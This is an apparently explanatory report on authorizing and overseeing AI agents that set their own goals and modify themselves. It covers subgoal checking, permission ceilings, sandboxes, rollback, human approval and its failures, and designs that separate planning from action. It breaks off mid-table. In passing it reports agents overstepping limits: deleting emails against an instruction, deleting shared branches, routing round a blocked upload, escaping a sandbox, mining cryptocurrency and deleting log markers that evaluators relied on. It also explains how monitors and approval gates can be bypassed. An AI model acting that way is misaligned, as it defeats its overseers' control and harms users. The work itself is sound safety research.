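A permission system normally checks actions one at a time. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a program they built that also checks the subgoals an agent sets for itself. Their work does not cover changes to the agent.

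A person first approves a root task contract. The contract lists the results the task must achieve, the states it must never bring about, the resources it may use, the obligations it must meet and the sequences of actions it may take. It uses a fixed vocabulary that a program can check. The agent may also explain a new goal in ordinary language, but the explanation carries no authority.

Their main example is an agent that must find out why a software deployment failed. It may select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and send customer traffic to the selected version. The contract forbids sending customers to unreviewed code. Compare two histories:

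- select the unreviewed version, record a review, send customers to it;
- select the unreviewed version, send customers to it.

Both end with the same step, which is allowed only after a review. A checker that uses only a list of permitted actions has to treat both cases the same way, so it either exposes customers to unreviewed code or blocks a legitimate release. A checker that inspects the final result detects the problem only after customers have reached the code. The program therefore has to keep track of what the agent has already done.

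In symbols, let t be the steps taken so far and L the set of all sequences that the contract permits. Then t⁻¹L is the set of ways to continue from t without leaving L. If K(parent) contains the continuations open under the current goal, a new goal's continuations K(new) must satisfy

K(new) ⊆ K(parent) ∩ t⁻¹L.

Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, it may stop, record a review, or record a review and then send customers to that version. If it instead adopts the goal "production responds" and plans to send customers to the unreviewed version immediately, the checker rejects the goal before the agent can act on it, because that plan is not a permitted continuation. The goal also fails another requirement, that achieving a subgoal must guarantee what the parent goal requires of it, because a website can respond while running unreviewed code.

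The checker also makes sure that the new goal uses no extra resources and drops no obligation. It returns "allow", "deny", "indeterminate" if it cannot reach an answer, or "reauthorize" if the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its request. The agent may pursue the goal only after "allow".

Circumstances can still change before the agent acts, so the program runs another check before each protected effect, meaning any outside action that the contract covers. It reserves one exact action, confirms that the goal and the policy are still current, and releases only that action. If an engineer tightens the policy after the program reserves an action, the reservation no longer works.

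### The matched cases

Zhu and Wang wrote two versions of each of 48 workflows, for a total of 96 cases. One version stayed within the contract and the other drifted outside it, for example by widening access to more accounts, relying on an outdated approval or taking steps in the wrong order. They based the task structure of half the workflows on public benchmarks. They ran every case under six kinds of control. All six controls let the 48 proper versions finish, but their results differed on the drifted versions.

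| Control | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state | Drifted cases stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 | 4 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 33 | 9 |
| Declared purpose, checked at each step | 33 | 9 |
| Check of the final state | 33, all detected afterwards | 4 |
| Full history and planned continuation | 0 | 37 |
| Zhu and Wang's complete mechanism | 0 | 48 |

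Keeping the history accounted for most of the improvement. The history-based control still let through eleven cases that broke some other limit without reaching a forbidden state. Five expanded the agent's resources, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined parallel subgoals without the required evidence.

The perfect score deserves less weight than the comparison. Zhu and Wang designed both the cases and the mechanism, so stopping 48 out of 48 mainly confirms that the program works as designed. No language model proposed the goals, so the study does not measure how often a real agent proposes a bad goal, or a good one that the contract's vocabulary cannot express. But the weakness of a plain list of actions does not depend on the choice of cases, because Zhu and Wang also prove that for some policies no such list can be both safe and fully permissive.

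### What the proofs assume

Their main theorem guarantees that the agent's protected effects stay within the root contract and never cause a forbidden state that the contract describes. It rests on eight assumptions:

- every protected effect passes through the monitor, and the monitor carries out exactly the effect it checked;
- the model of the world covers what those effects can do, and each goal's listed continuations cover everything the agent might do in pursuing it;
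- the checker applies its rules correctly, and changes to policies, goals and the world occur in one definite order;
- the contract is sound at the start, and a single person or organisation holds authority over the task.

The theorem does not assume that the planner, the part of the agent that proposes goals, is honest or competent. This is useful for self-modifying agents, because a planner that rewrites itself gets no more trust than before. But a modification could break the theorem's other assumptions. If the maintenance agent writes a tool that reaches the outside world without passing through the monitor, the proof does not cover anything the agent does with that tool.

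### When the agent changes after receiving permission

Chen and colleagues argue that safety has to hold through each change in an agent's state, an idea that applies to limits on both goals and self-modification. Even if a memory was acceptable when the agent stored it, it must be checked again when the agent uses it, because an observation may by then have become an instruction.

AuthMem-Bench tests whether an agent's memory preserves how much authority the source of a statement had. In one pipeline, adding explicit labels for that authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks hardly changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. However, the labels cannot help with information that the agent's memory has already lost.

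Permissions raise the same problem as memories. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that permissions that suit an agent at the start of a task may no longer suit it later, and that the problem is worse if the agent modifies itself. If a company authorises a maintenance agent that then modifies itself, the original authorisation may not cover the modified agent.

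*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a way to handle this. When a user grants permission, the grant sets a ceiling B on the effects it can ever allow. It also lists the kinds of change to the agent that the grant may survive, which the paper calls its transition envelope. If P(proposed) is the authority proposed for time t, then the authority in force is

P(t) = P(proposed) ∩ B.

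Suppose that B allows the maintenance agent to restart servers and edit configuration files. After a good month, the agent asks for access to customer records as well. The monitor discards that part of the request however well the agent has performed, because evidence can determine how much of B is active, but only the user can replace B with a new ceiling.

The transition envelope sets which changes an agent can make to itself without having its grant suspended. The company might let the agent keep its grant when it adds notes or restart scripts, but not when it changes its alarm rule. After a change to that rule, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even an ordinary restart well below the ceiling. The restart itself is no more dangerous than before, but the changed agent may choose to restart servers for different reasons.

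Chen and colleagues point out that the paper's guarantee depends on complete monitoring that the agent cannot tamper with, and that it does not establish how often permissions become outdated in practice or how a company should choose the ceiling and the envelope. The choice is difficult because a grant with a wide envelope survives the five-minute rule, while a narrow envelope may make the agent stop work whenever it writes itself a note. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the strictest option, which ties a grant to the exact contents of the agent's files. Changing a single byte then requires new permission, even if the change only makes the agent do less.

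### Sandboxes, budgets and rollback

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching anything outside. Engineers can test a modified agent there before it touches the booking service, so that a bad version can ruin only copies of files. But they usually have to leave some openings, since an agent that writes software needs to download packages. Chen and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a connection provided for such downloads became a route to the internet. They do not present the incident as a case of self-modification, but a modified agent could escape a sandbox through the same kind of opening. A sandbox also gives no protection once engineers have moved the agent out of it.

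Resource budgets cap an agent's spending, computing power, running time or number of actions. They stop a faulty loop from running indefinitely and catch some faults that a test of success would miss. For example, a rule to retry failed searches may keep the success rate high while multiplying the bill. But budgets don't prevent harmful actions that use few resources, such as deleting a database.

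A budget also needs to limit the combined spending of an agent's copies. If the maintenance agent makes five copies of itself and each inherits a limit of $200 a month, together they can spend $1,000. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* therefore treats the division of authority among copies as part of the authorisation problem. Yang applies a similar restriction to agents that inherit parts from two parents. The new agent can start only with permissions that both parents have and the owner has approved.

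Versioning keeps each accepted version of the agent with a record of what changed. Versioning does not prevent harm by itself, but engineers need it to find a harmful change and restore an earlier version, which is called rollback. Rollback can stop a bad rule from affecting future decisions.

Rollback can undo only the consequences that engineers find. Suppose the maintenance agent saved a note that Monday alarms are harmless, wrote a script based on the note, and sent a summary to another agent. Deleting the note leaves the script and the summary in place. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish containing a failure from repairing its cause, and they recommend tracing what came from a bad update before deleting it, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence. Rollback also cannot recall an email that a customer has already read. Engineers have to check the restored version's permissions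 too, because it might regain access that the company had since withdrawn.

### The maintenance agent under these limits

Suppose the booking company adopts all of these controls. Its contract lets the agent read logs, restart the booking servers, edit their configuration and spend $200 a month. The contract defines reliability by the results of a separate program that tries to make a booking every minute.

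Many worrying goals would then fail early. If all its network traffic passed through the monitor, the agent could not rent servers beyond its budget or mine cryptocurrency through an unapproved connection, as Alibaba's model apparently did. It also could not substitute a low number of recorded incidents for reliability, because the test bookings can fail even when few incidents are recorded.

The five-minute alarm rule is much harder to stop, because permissions restrict an agent's actions and this rule causes harm by letting the agent ignore alarms, which requires no server access, money or new tool. The company could add an obligation that every failed test booking be investigated before the agent closes its monthly task. The agent could not then report success while ignoring four-minute outages. But it could still fail to investigate them, since Zhu and Wang's method can block a forbidden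 step without guaranteeing that the agent takes a necessary one. The company would also have to think of the obligation beforehand.

### Goals in ordinary language

People rarely express goals in a form that a program can check. The company's actual instruction was "keep the service reliable", and somebody has to translate it into states, actions and obligations. Zhu and Wang leave this translation outside their system and require a trusted party to approve the result.

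*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes using a language model to translate requests into permission policies as circular. If the model that needs permission also writes the policy, its mistakes, or someone's manipulation of it, can become part of the policy. The paper reports some progress with a system called PAuth, which derives permissions from small pieces of a written request. These permissions are narrower than those granted through the broad consent screens many apps use.

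The paper describes three partial remedies, none of which has a formal guarantee yet. The system can show the user a readable list of proposed permissions to accept, narrow or reject, although this takes effort and attention. Companies can prepare standard permissions for common tasks, which are easier to verify but less flexible. Researchers could develop a formal method for translating language into policy, but this would require advances in language understanding and policy theory. For the booking company, standard permissions for server maintenance are probably the best option, because the work is repetitive and its dangerous actions are fairly well known.

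### Effects that the monitor does not cover

A monitor cannot stop an effect that bypasses it, and even a monitored action may have effects that the contract does not describe. An OpenClaw agent published its attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh in a blog that its operator had told it to write. A contract that allowed blog posts would have allowed that one too, unless it also restricted what they could contain. A program can easily check which website an agent writes to, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the writing will hurt somebody.

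The limits are therefore strongest for actions with a few well-understood results. Zhu and Wang suggest applying them to coding agents. An agent could read a repository, edit a test, run the code in a sandbox and freely change its method of repair, without gaining access to passwords or live customer traffic. They also suggest agents that handle refunds within set limits on amount, time and customer account. Such a contract would be much harder to write for an agent that negotiates, publishes or does open-ended research.

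### Useful goals that the limits would block

Zhu and Wang's checker blocks an action whenever it cannot establish that the action is allowed. This is sensible for dangerous actions, but an incomplete contract can also stop harmless work. For example, if the maintenance agent discovers that a new kind of database index would halve waiting times, but the contract has no term for creating an index, the agent cannot add it.

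Zhu and Wang's version also limits size. It handles at most 64 goals under one contract and 256 possible continuations for each goal, and returns "indeterminate" beyond those limits. A typical goal check took less than a tenth of a millisecond on their computer, but a check with the maximum number of continuations took about 140 times as long as their smaller baseline case. The extra time is negligible for routine repairs but could matter for an agent that plans months of research. Such an agent's most valuable ideas may also be ones that nobody thought to include in the contract.

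A company can reduce these losses by writing a broader contract, but each addition also lets the system do more in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. The company can instead keep the contract narrow and have a person decide the cases it does not cover.

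## Human approval for high-stakes goals and changes

A company that refers unusual cases to a person must still decide what to show that person. It can ask for approval of a goal, a plan, a single action or a change to the agent itself, and approving one of these does not mean approving the others. Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents and prefer systems that keep some human control, but they add that the balance of risk and benefit depends partly on how people are involved.

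### Four things a person can approve

When the maintenance agent sets out to cut false alarms, an engineer could review the project at any of four points.

| What she approves | What the request contains | What she can catch | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Spend less time on false alarms" | A goal the company does not want, such as keeping recorded incidents low | A harmful way of pursuing a good goal |
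| A plan | Study last month's alarms, find those that cleared by themselves, write a rule to skip them | A risky method, before the agent has spent any effort on it | Details the agent has yet to work out, such as the five-minute limit, and later departures from the plan |
| An action | Restart the second booking server | The wrong server, or a bad time to restart it | The purpose of the action, and anything the agent fails to do |
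| A self-modification | The exact text of the new alarm rule | A rule that skips real outages | The goals that the changed agent will choose later |

Approving actions is the least useful of the four against the five-minute rule, because ignoring an alarm never produces a request.

An agent can also treat a broad approval as covering something the person never considered. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, which the user had not approved. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

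### Sorting by stakes

Asking the engineer for approval at all four points about everything would be overwhelming, so most designs are meant to require it only when the stakes are high. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow the low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person. Yang's "hybrid" mode lets an agent make routine, reversible decisions alone. The owner must approve any change that would expand the agent's authority, but changes that reduce it can take effect immediately.

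For an agent that sets goals and modifies itself, the company should also ask whether a proposal affects other people, adds permissions, or alters a goal or a safeguard. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a program reviews actions in the user's place, has similar rules that block the agent from switching off logs, editing its own permission settings, or changing shared systems that it did not create.

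The five-minute alarm rule adds no permissions and is easy to reverse, but alarms are a safeguard, and the rule changes which ones the agent investigates. If the company averaged its answers into a single score, the rule would probably look harmless. One worrying answer should therefore be enough to send a proposal to a person.

### Who does the sorting

An agent that rates the stakes of its own proposals can rate them too low without intending to deceive. The maintenance agent proposes to skip short alarms because it has concluded that they are unimportant, so it will describe the new rule as a minor change. Its rating depends on the same judgement that the engineer is supposed to check.

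Auto mode uses a separate model, the classifier, for the sorting. The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent tries to run, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

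Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested another kind of sorter, a language model that reads descriptions of tools and labels them by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a rule that a given consequence must never happen, the sorter failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because many of its mistakes were high-confidence.

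The company can sort some proposals without using judgement. It can list the files that hold the agent's goals, alarm rules and permission settings, and treat any proposal to edit them as high-stakes, however the agent describes it. This rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but the list must include every file that the agent treats as an instruction, which for some agents includes their own notes.

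### Two hundred proposals a day

Suppose a group of maintenance agents makes 200 proposals a day, of which 2% are high-stakes, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing everything takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, more than four engineers can do in a working day. Reviewing only the four high-stakes proposals takes 40 minutes. If the sorter misses 5% of these, 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 go unreviewed each day, or about one every five days.

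A real sorter also sends some ordinary proposals to the reviewer by mistake. The last two rows of the table use the error rates Anthropic measured for the full classifier and for its fast first stage, which blocks anything doubtful.

| Arrangement | Proposals reviewed per day | Reviewer's time | High-stakes proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 200 | 33 hours | None |
| Perfect sorter | 4 | 40 minutes | None |
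| Misses 5%, no false alarms | 3.8 | 38 minutes | One every 5 days |
| Misses 17%, 0.4% false alarms | 4.1 | 41 minutes | Two every 3 days |
| Misses 6.6%, 8.5% false alarms | 20.4 | 3 hours 24 minutes | One every 4 days |

Ordinary proposals outnumber high-stakes ones by 49 to 1, so if the sorter wrongly flags 8.5% of them, they make up about four-fifths of the proposals that reach the reviewer. The company would pay for nearly three extra hours of review to catch one more high-stakes proposal every two or three days. That may be worthwhile if the proposals could destroy customer records. However, Anthropic measured its rates on a coding agent's commands, and a sorter of goals and self-modifications might do better or worse.

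Even one miss every five days is about 73 a year. Unlike a missed action, which is over once the agent has taken it, a missed self-modification keeps affecting what the agent does.

### What people do with approval requests

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a bad proposal will reject it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little about how well users review them. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session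 to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People call this decline approval fatigue, in which someone who has answered many requests stops reading them. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so shorter sessions alone would not have solved the problem.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the product that includes the classifier. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. The difference between people and the classifier was smaller in real users' work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

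Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, has had mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and the other studies of experts doing such tasks found a much weaker bias. An engineer responsible for the booking service would therefore probably do better than a paid tester, but she might not catch everything.

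Lay users often approve actions they never asked for. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Some may have liked what the assistant proposed, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

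Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide most cases as they arose. They received fewer requests, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules affected which requests they saw, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the result does not support the hope that people will examine requests more carefully if they receive fewer.

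Many users turn off approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Resilient Cyber describes another Anthropic study, in which newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic attributed this to growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Both explanations could be true, since Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt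 the agent more often. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

Identifying high-stakes proposals for human review does little good if the reviewer approves most of the harmful ones. Suppose one high-stakes proposal a day is harmful, the sorter lets 5% of these through without review, and the reviewer rejects only 13.6% of those she sees. About six harmful proposals would then take effect each week, and even a perfect sorter would leave the number at about six. With the original sorter, a reviewer who rejected three-quarters of the harmful proposals she saw would reduce it to about two.

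People seem to look more closely at some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. They may reject many plans because they are unhelpful rather than dangerous, but a plan at least gives them something to disagree with.

### The deleted inbox

An approval requirement doesn't help if the agent acts without asking. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

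The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, which shortens a conversation when it becomes too long for the model. This may have removed her instruction. Dataconomy states this as fact, but it is her own diagnosis, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. If she is right, the model was no longer receiving her instruction, so the agent did not decide to disobey it. The earlier weeks could not have revealed this problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

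Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue had told the agent to ask her before deleting email, which works only while that request is in the model's context and the model follows it. An enforced gate, run by a separate program, would have held every deletion until she approved it, regardless of what was in the model's context. She could also have given the agent credentials that let it read her email but not delete it.

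OpenClaw can require approval for commands that an agent runs on a user's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, each approval covers one exact command in one folder. If OpenClaw can identify the file that the command will run, it also checks that the file has not changed since the approval. If it cannot reach anyone to ask, it normally refuses to run the command. But users have to turn these protections on, because OpenClaw runs such commands without asking by default. Its developers say they chose this default for setups with one trusted operator.

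An approval requirement also has to cover every way an agent could get the same result. OpenClaw's documentation warns that forbidding the file-editing tool does not stop an agent from changing files with an ordinary command. A self-modifying agent might be able to change the approval settings themselves this way, unless the company keeps them out of the agent's reach.

### Changes that reviewers cannot follow

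An engineer may read a request carefully and still not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A rewrite of the procedure an agent uses to improve itself would be far harder to judge, and its effect on the agent's later goals would be even harder to judge.

One proposed remedy is to have an independent model review the change too. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be because its study of the classifier's misses found that the classifier recognised danger fairly well but was poor at judging whether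 the user had agreed to it, which the user knows better than any model.

This division of work is sensible for commands, though the evidence does not cover self-modifications. Anthropic's classifier was also not fully independent of the agent, since it was a Claude model and may share some of the agent's blind spots. A company could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and by keeping the agent's arguments out of the review.

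The reviewer also needs better evidence than the text of the change. For the five-minute rule, a program could run the old and new versions of the agent on the same alarms and list the alarms they handled differently. An engineer who could not evaluate the rule in the abstract might easily spot a failed payment system on that list. If neither she nor the reviewing model can predict what a change will do, the company can refuse it by default. This will block some good changes, but it avoids approving changes only because nobody found an objection.

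### Approved steps that add up

An engineer who approves every step correctly can still approve a bad result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the report's data came from.

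Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests like this in four formats, with 20 people per format. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
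| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. With either format, reviewers approved seven of the 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. These violations are the most similar to a long series of self-modifications, so the evidence for the remedy is weakest in the cases where the maintenance agent would most need it.

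The program that traced the consequences did better when it could block actions itself. In tests with one small open model, it reduced the runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 52 of 120 to six. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 38% when the researchers removed its comparison with the user's restriction and left it to judge which actions were risky in general.

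The same method could apply to self-modifications. If the maintenance agent asks five times to extend the time limit in its alarm rule by one minute, each request looks trivial, but the changes add up. Each request should therefore include a comparison of the proposed version with the root goal and with the last version that a person examined in full. The comparison might read: "Since March, the agent has stopped investigating outages shorter than five minutes. The company asked for a reliable service." But a program can trace a copied invoice more easily than a changed purpose, so a person would still have to identify the consequences that matter.

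### The cost of waiting

While a proposal waits for approval, the company goes without any benefit the change would bring. Waiting can also do direct harm, for example if the booking servers run out of memory while the only engineer who can approve a restart is asleep.

Work can continue even when a system refuses by default. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system turns to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means if an agent can find another way to do the same thing. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A refusal therefore has to cover the result the person rejected, not only the command that would have produced it.

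Refusing a request is also unsafe when doing nothing would cause harm. The company can approve urgent, well-understood actions in advance, such as restarting a booking server that has run out of memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help an engineer decide quickly on actions that haven't been approved in advance.

Goals and self-modifications are rarely too urgent to wait for human approval. If a company's agent proposes a new alarm rule and has to wait until morning for approval, it uses the old rule for another night, and the company loses a few hours of work to false alarms. Waiting would be a bigger problem for a laboratory whose agents improve themselves every hour, because each delayed change also delays those that build on it. But if the laboratory accepted a bad change, it would have to undo the later changes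 that built on it too.

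## Separating the choice of goals from their execution

Even when a person carefully reviews its work at certain points, a single agent may still think up a goal, plan how to reach it, do the work and rewrite itself. Some researchers would divide these jobs so that whatever proposes or selects goals neither carries them out nor rewrites the system. This would prevent a component that only writes proposals from acting on a bad one, and would also prevent a component that only performs tasks from choosing its next task.

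### Services instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes replacing the general-purpose agent with a large collection of AI services, called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a type of task, such as translation, and people supply the goals. One service develops new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

Under this model, the booking company would use separate services instead of a maintenance agent, perhaps one to sort alarms, another to diagnose faults and a third to restart servers. If the sorter wasted too much time on false alarms, an engineer would ask a development service for a better one. The sorter would not decide that it needed improving or help build its replacement. AI technology would still improve itself, because AI services would help build better ones, but Drexler argues that adding an ability does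 not require any system to modify itself.

A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, benefits from extensive knowledge of the world, even though its only task is to translate. This matters for the proposal because people would have little use for safe services with almost no knowledge.

Drexler says that services could still help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. If the company let its sorter, diagnosis service and development service call one another with no engineer in between, it would have rebuilt the maintenance agent.

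### Planning, choosing and acting

In a later essay, Drexler describes the open agency, a way to organise AI systems for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. It works roughly as follows.

1. People give a goal, as a prompt, to several different generative models, which produce a variety of plans.
2. Independent critics, which also differ from one another, help to compare the plans and select one.
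3. Task agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget.
4. Separate monitors evaluate the results, and people use their findings to revise the plan.

A single agent that did all four jobs could hide its goals and plans. In an open agency, the planning model receives its goal from outside, so it has no reason to defend that goal when somebody changes the prompt. It must also write down its plans, and the critics can reject any that it explains poorly. People already use AI like this when they ask for several travel itineraries, choose one and let a program make the reservations. Drexler considers a single agent efficient and unproblematic for driving or board games, where decisions have to be fast.

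A planner can still influence the choice by how it describes the options. Drexler's 2019 report says the planner's incentive to do so depends on what its training rewards. A planner rewarded for the results that follow from its advice can get more reward by manipulating people into accepting it. Persuasion brings no extra reward if training scores only how well a plan would work once adopted. Drexler warns that competition may still favour AI systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

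### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

People who choose goals need to know what is likely to happen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that would only provide this information. It would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They foresee using it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents in advance, and help researchers build more advanced AI safely. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that agency depends on a system's available actions, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Their design would restrict the actions and the goals while increasing the intelligence.

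LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two main ways in which Scientist AI's training would differ from a language model's. The training data would record most text as someone's claim, with its source and date, and leave open whether the claim is true. A web page that calls short alarms harmless would become "this page said that short alarms are harmless", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether they are. The predictor should therefore learn why people write what they write without learning to imitate them.

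The other difference is consequence-invariance, which means training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and tries to forecast the World Cup. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could do something similar if engineers scored it on events its answers could affect, so they would score it only against a fixed set of existing data. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asked.

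The predictor would take no actions. A separate program, the scaffold, would put questions to it and handle the answers by rules that people can inspect. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, include a guardrail in this program. Let H be a harm that the designers have named. The scaffold withholds an answer if

logit(probability of H if it releases the answer) − logit(probability of H if it does not) ≥ α,

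where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a limit that the designers choose. The predictor itself estimates both probabilities.

The same test could block a self-modification. Suppose H is "customers lose bookings in an outage that nobody investigates". The predictor estimates a 2% chance of this under the present alarm rules and a 6% chance under the maintenance agent's five-minute rule. The difference in logits is about 1.14, so the scaffold would block the rule if α were 0.5. If the company had listed only the loss of customer records as a harm, the rule would pass.

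Like the risk condition in Yang's design, this limit applies to one decision at a time. Twenty changes that each added 0.1 would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by about seven. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, though they leave the details to future work. They also assume that withholding is the cautious choice, which is reasonable for a new alarm rule but not for a restart that the booking servers need at once.

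A company could also put the predictor in a loop that repeatedly queries it for the action that would most increase bookings, then takes that action. The result would be an agent, although anyone could read its goal in the scaffold's code. The 2026 paper does not rule out this use, but its guarantees do not cover the safety of agents built this way.

### How far Scientist AI has got

The published case for Scientist AI is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting text into facts and claims must achieve, but they provide no finished algorithm and leave empirical tests to later work. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that LawZero would spend the C$300 million on researchers and computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, says that LawZero plans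 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

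### Separate permissions for each change

A company that still wants its agent to keep improving itself can divide the process of self-modification the way Drexler divides planning from action. Yang's design already does part of this by keeping the evaluator where the agent cannot write to it. A full division would give each component its own permissions.

| Component | What it can read | What it can write |
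|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Service records and reasons for past rejections | Proposals |
| Evaluator | Proposals, the root goal and hidden tests | Verdicts |
| Installer | Proposals that have passed | The running agent's files, using only the exact text that passed |
| Running agent | Its instructions and the current task | The booking servers, within its permissions |

The installer can be a short program that only compares two files, so a persuasive explanation from the proposer has no effect on it.

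Separating the evaluator is not enough if another component produces the evidence it uses, as happened when the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the log markers. The evaluator therefore needs records that neither the proposer nor the running agent can alter. The same experiment also offers some support for hiding the tests.

### One alarm rule in two designs

Suppose that one of last month's alarms was for a real outage, which lasted four minutes. But in the maintenance agent's notes, "outage" means only a failure longer than five minutes. The table shows what happens to the agent's alarm rule under each design.

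| Step | One integrated agent | Separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The agent decides to spend less time on false alarms. | The proposer suggests several goals, and an engineer picks this one. |
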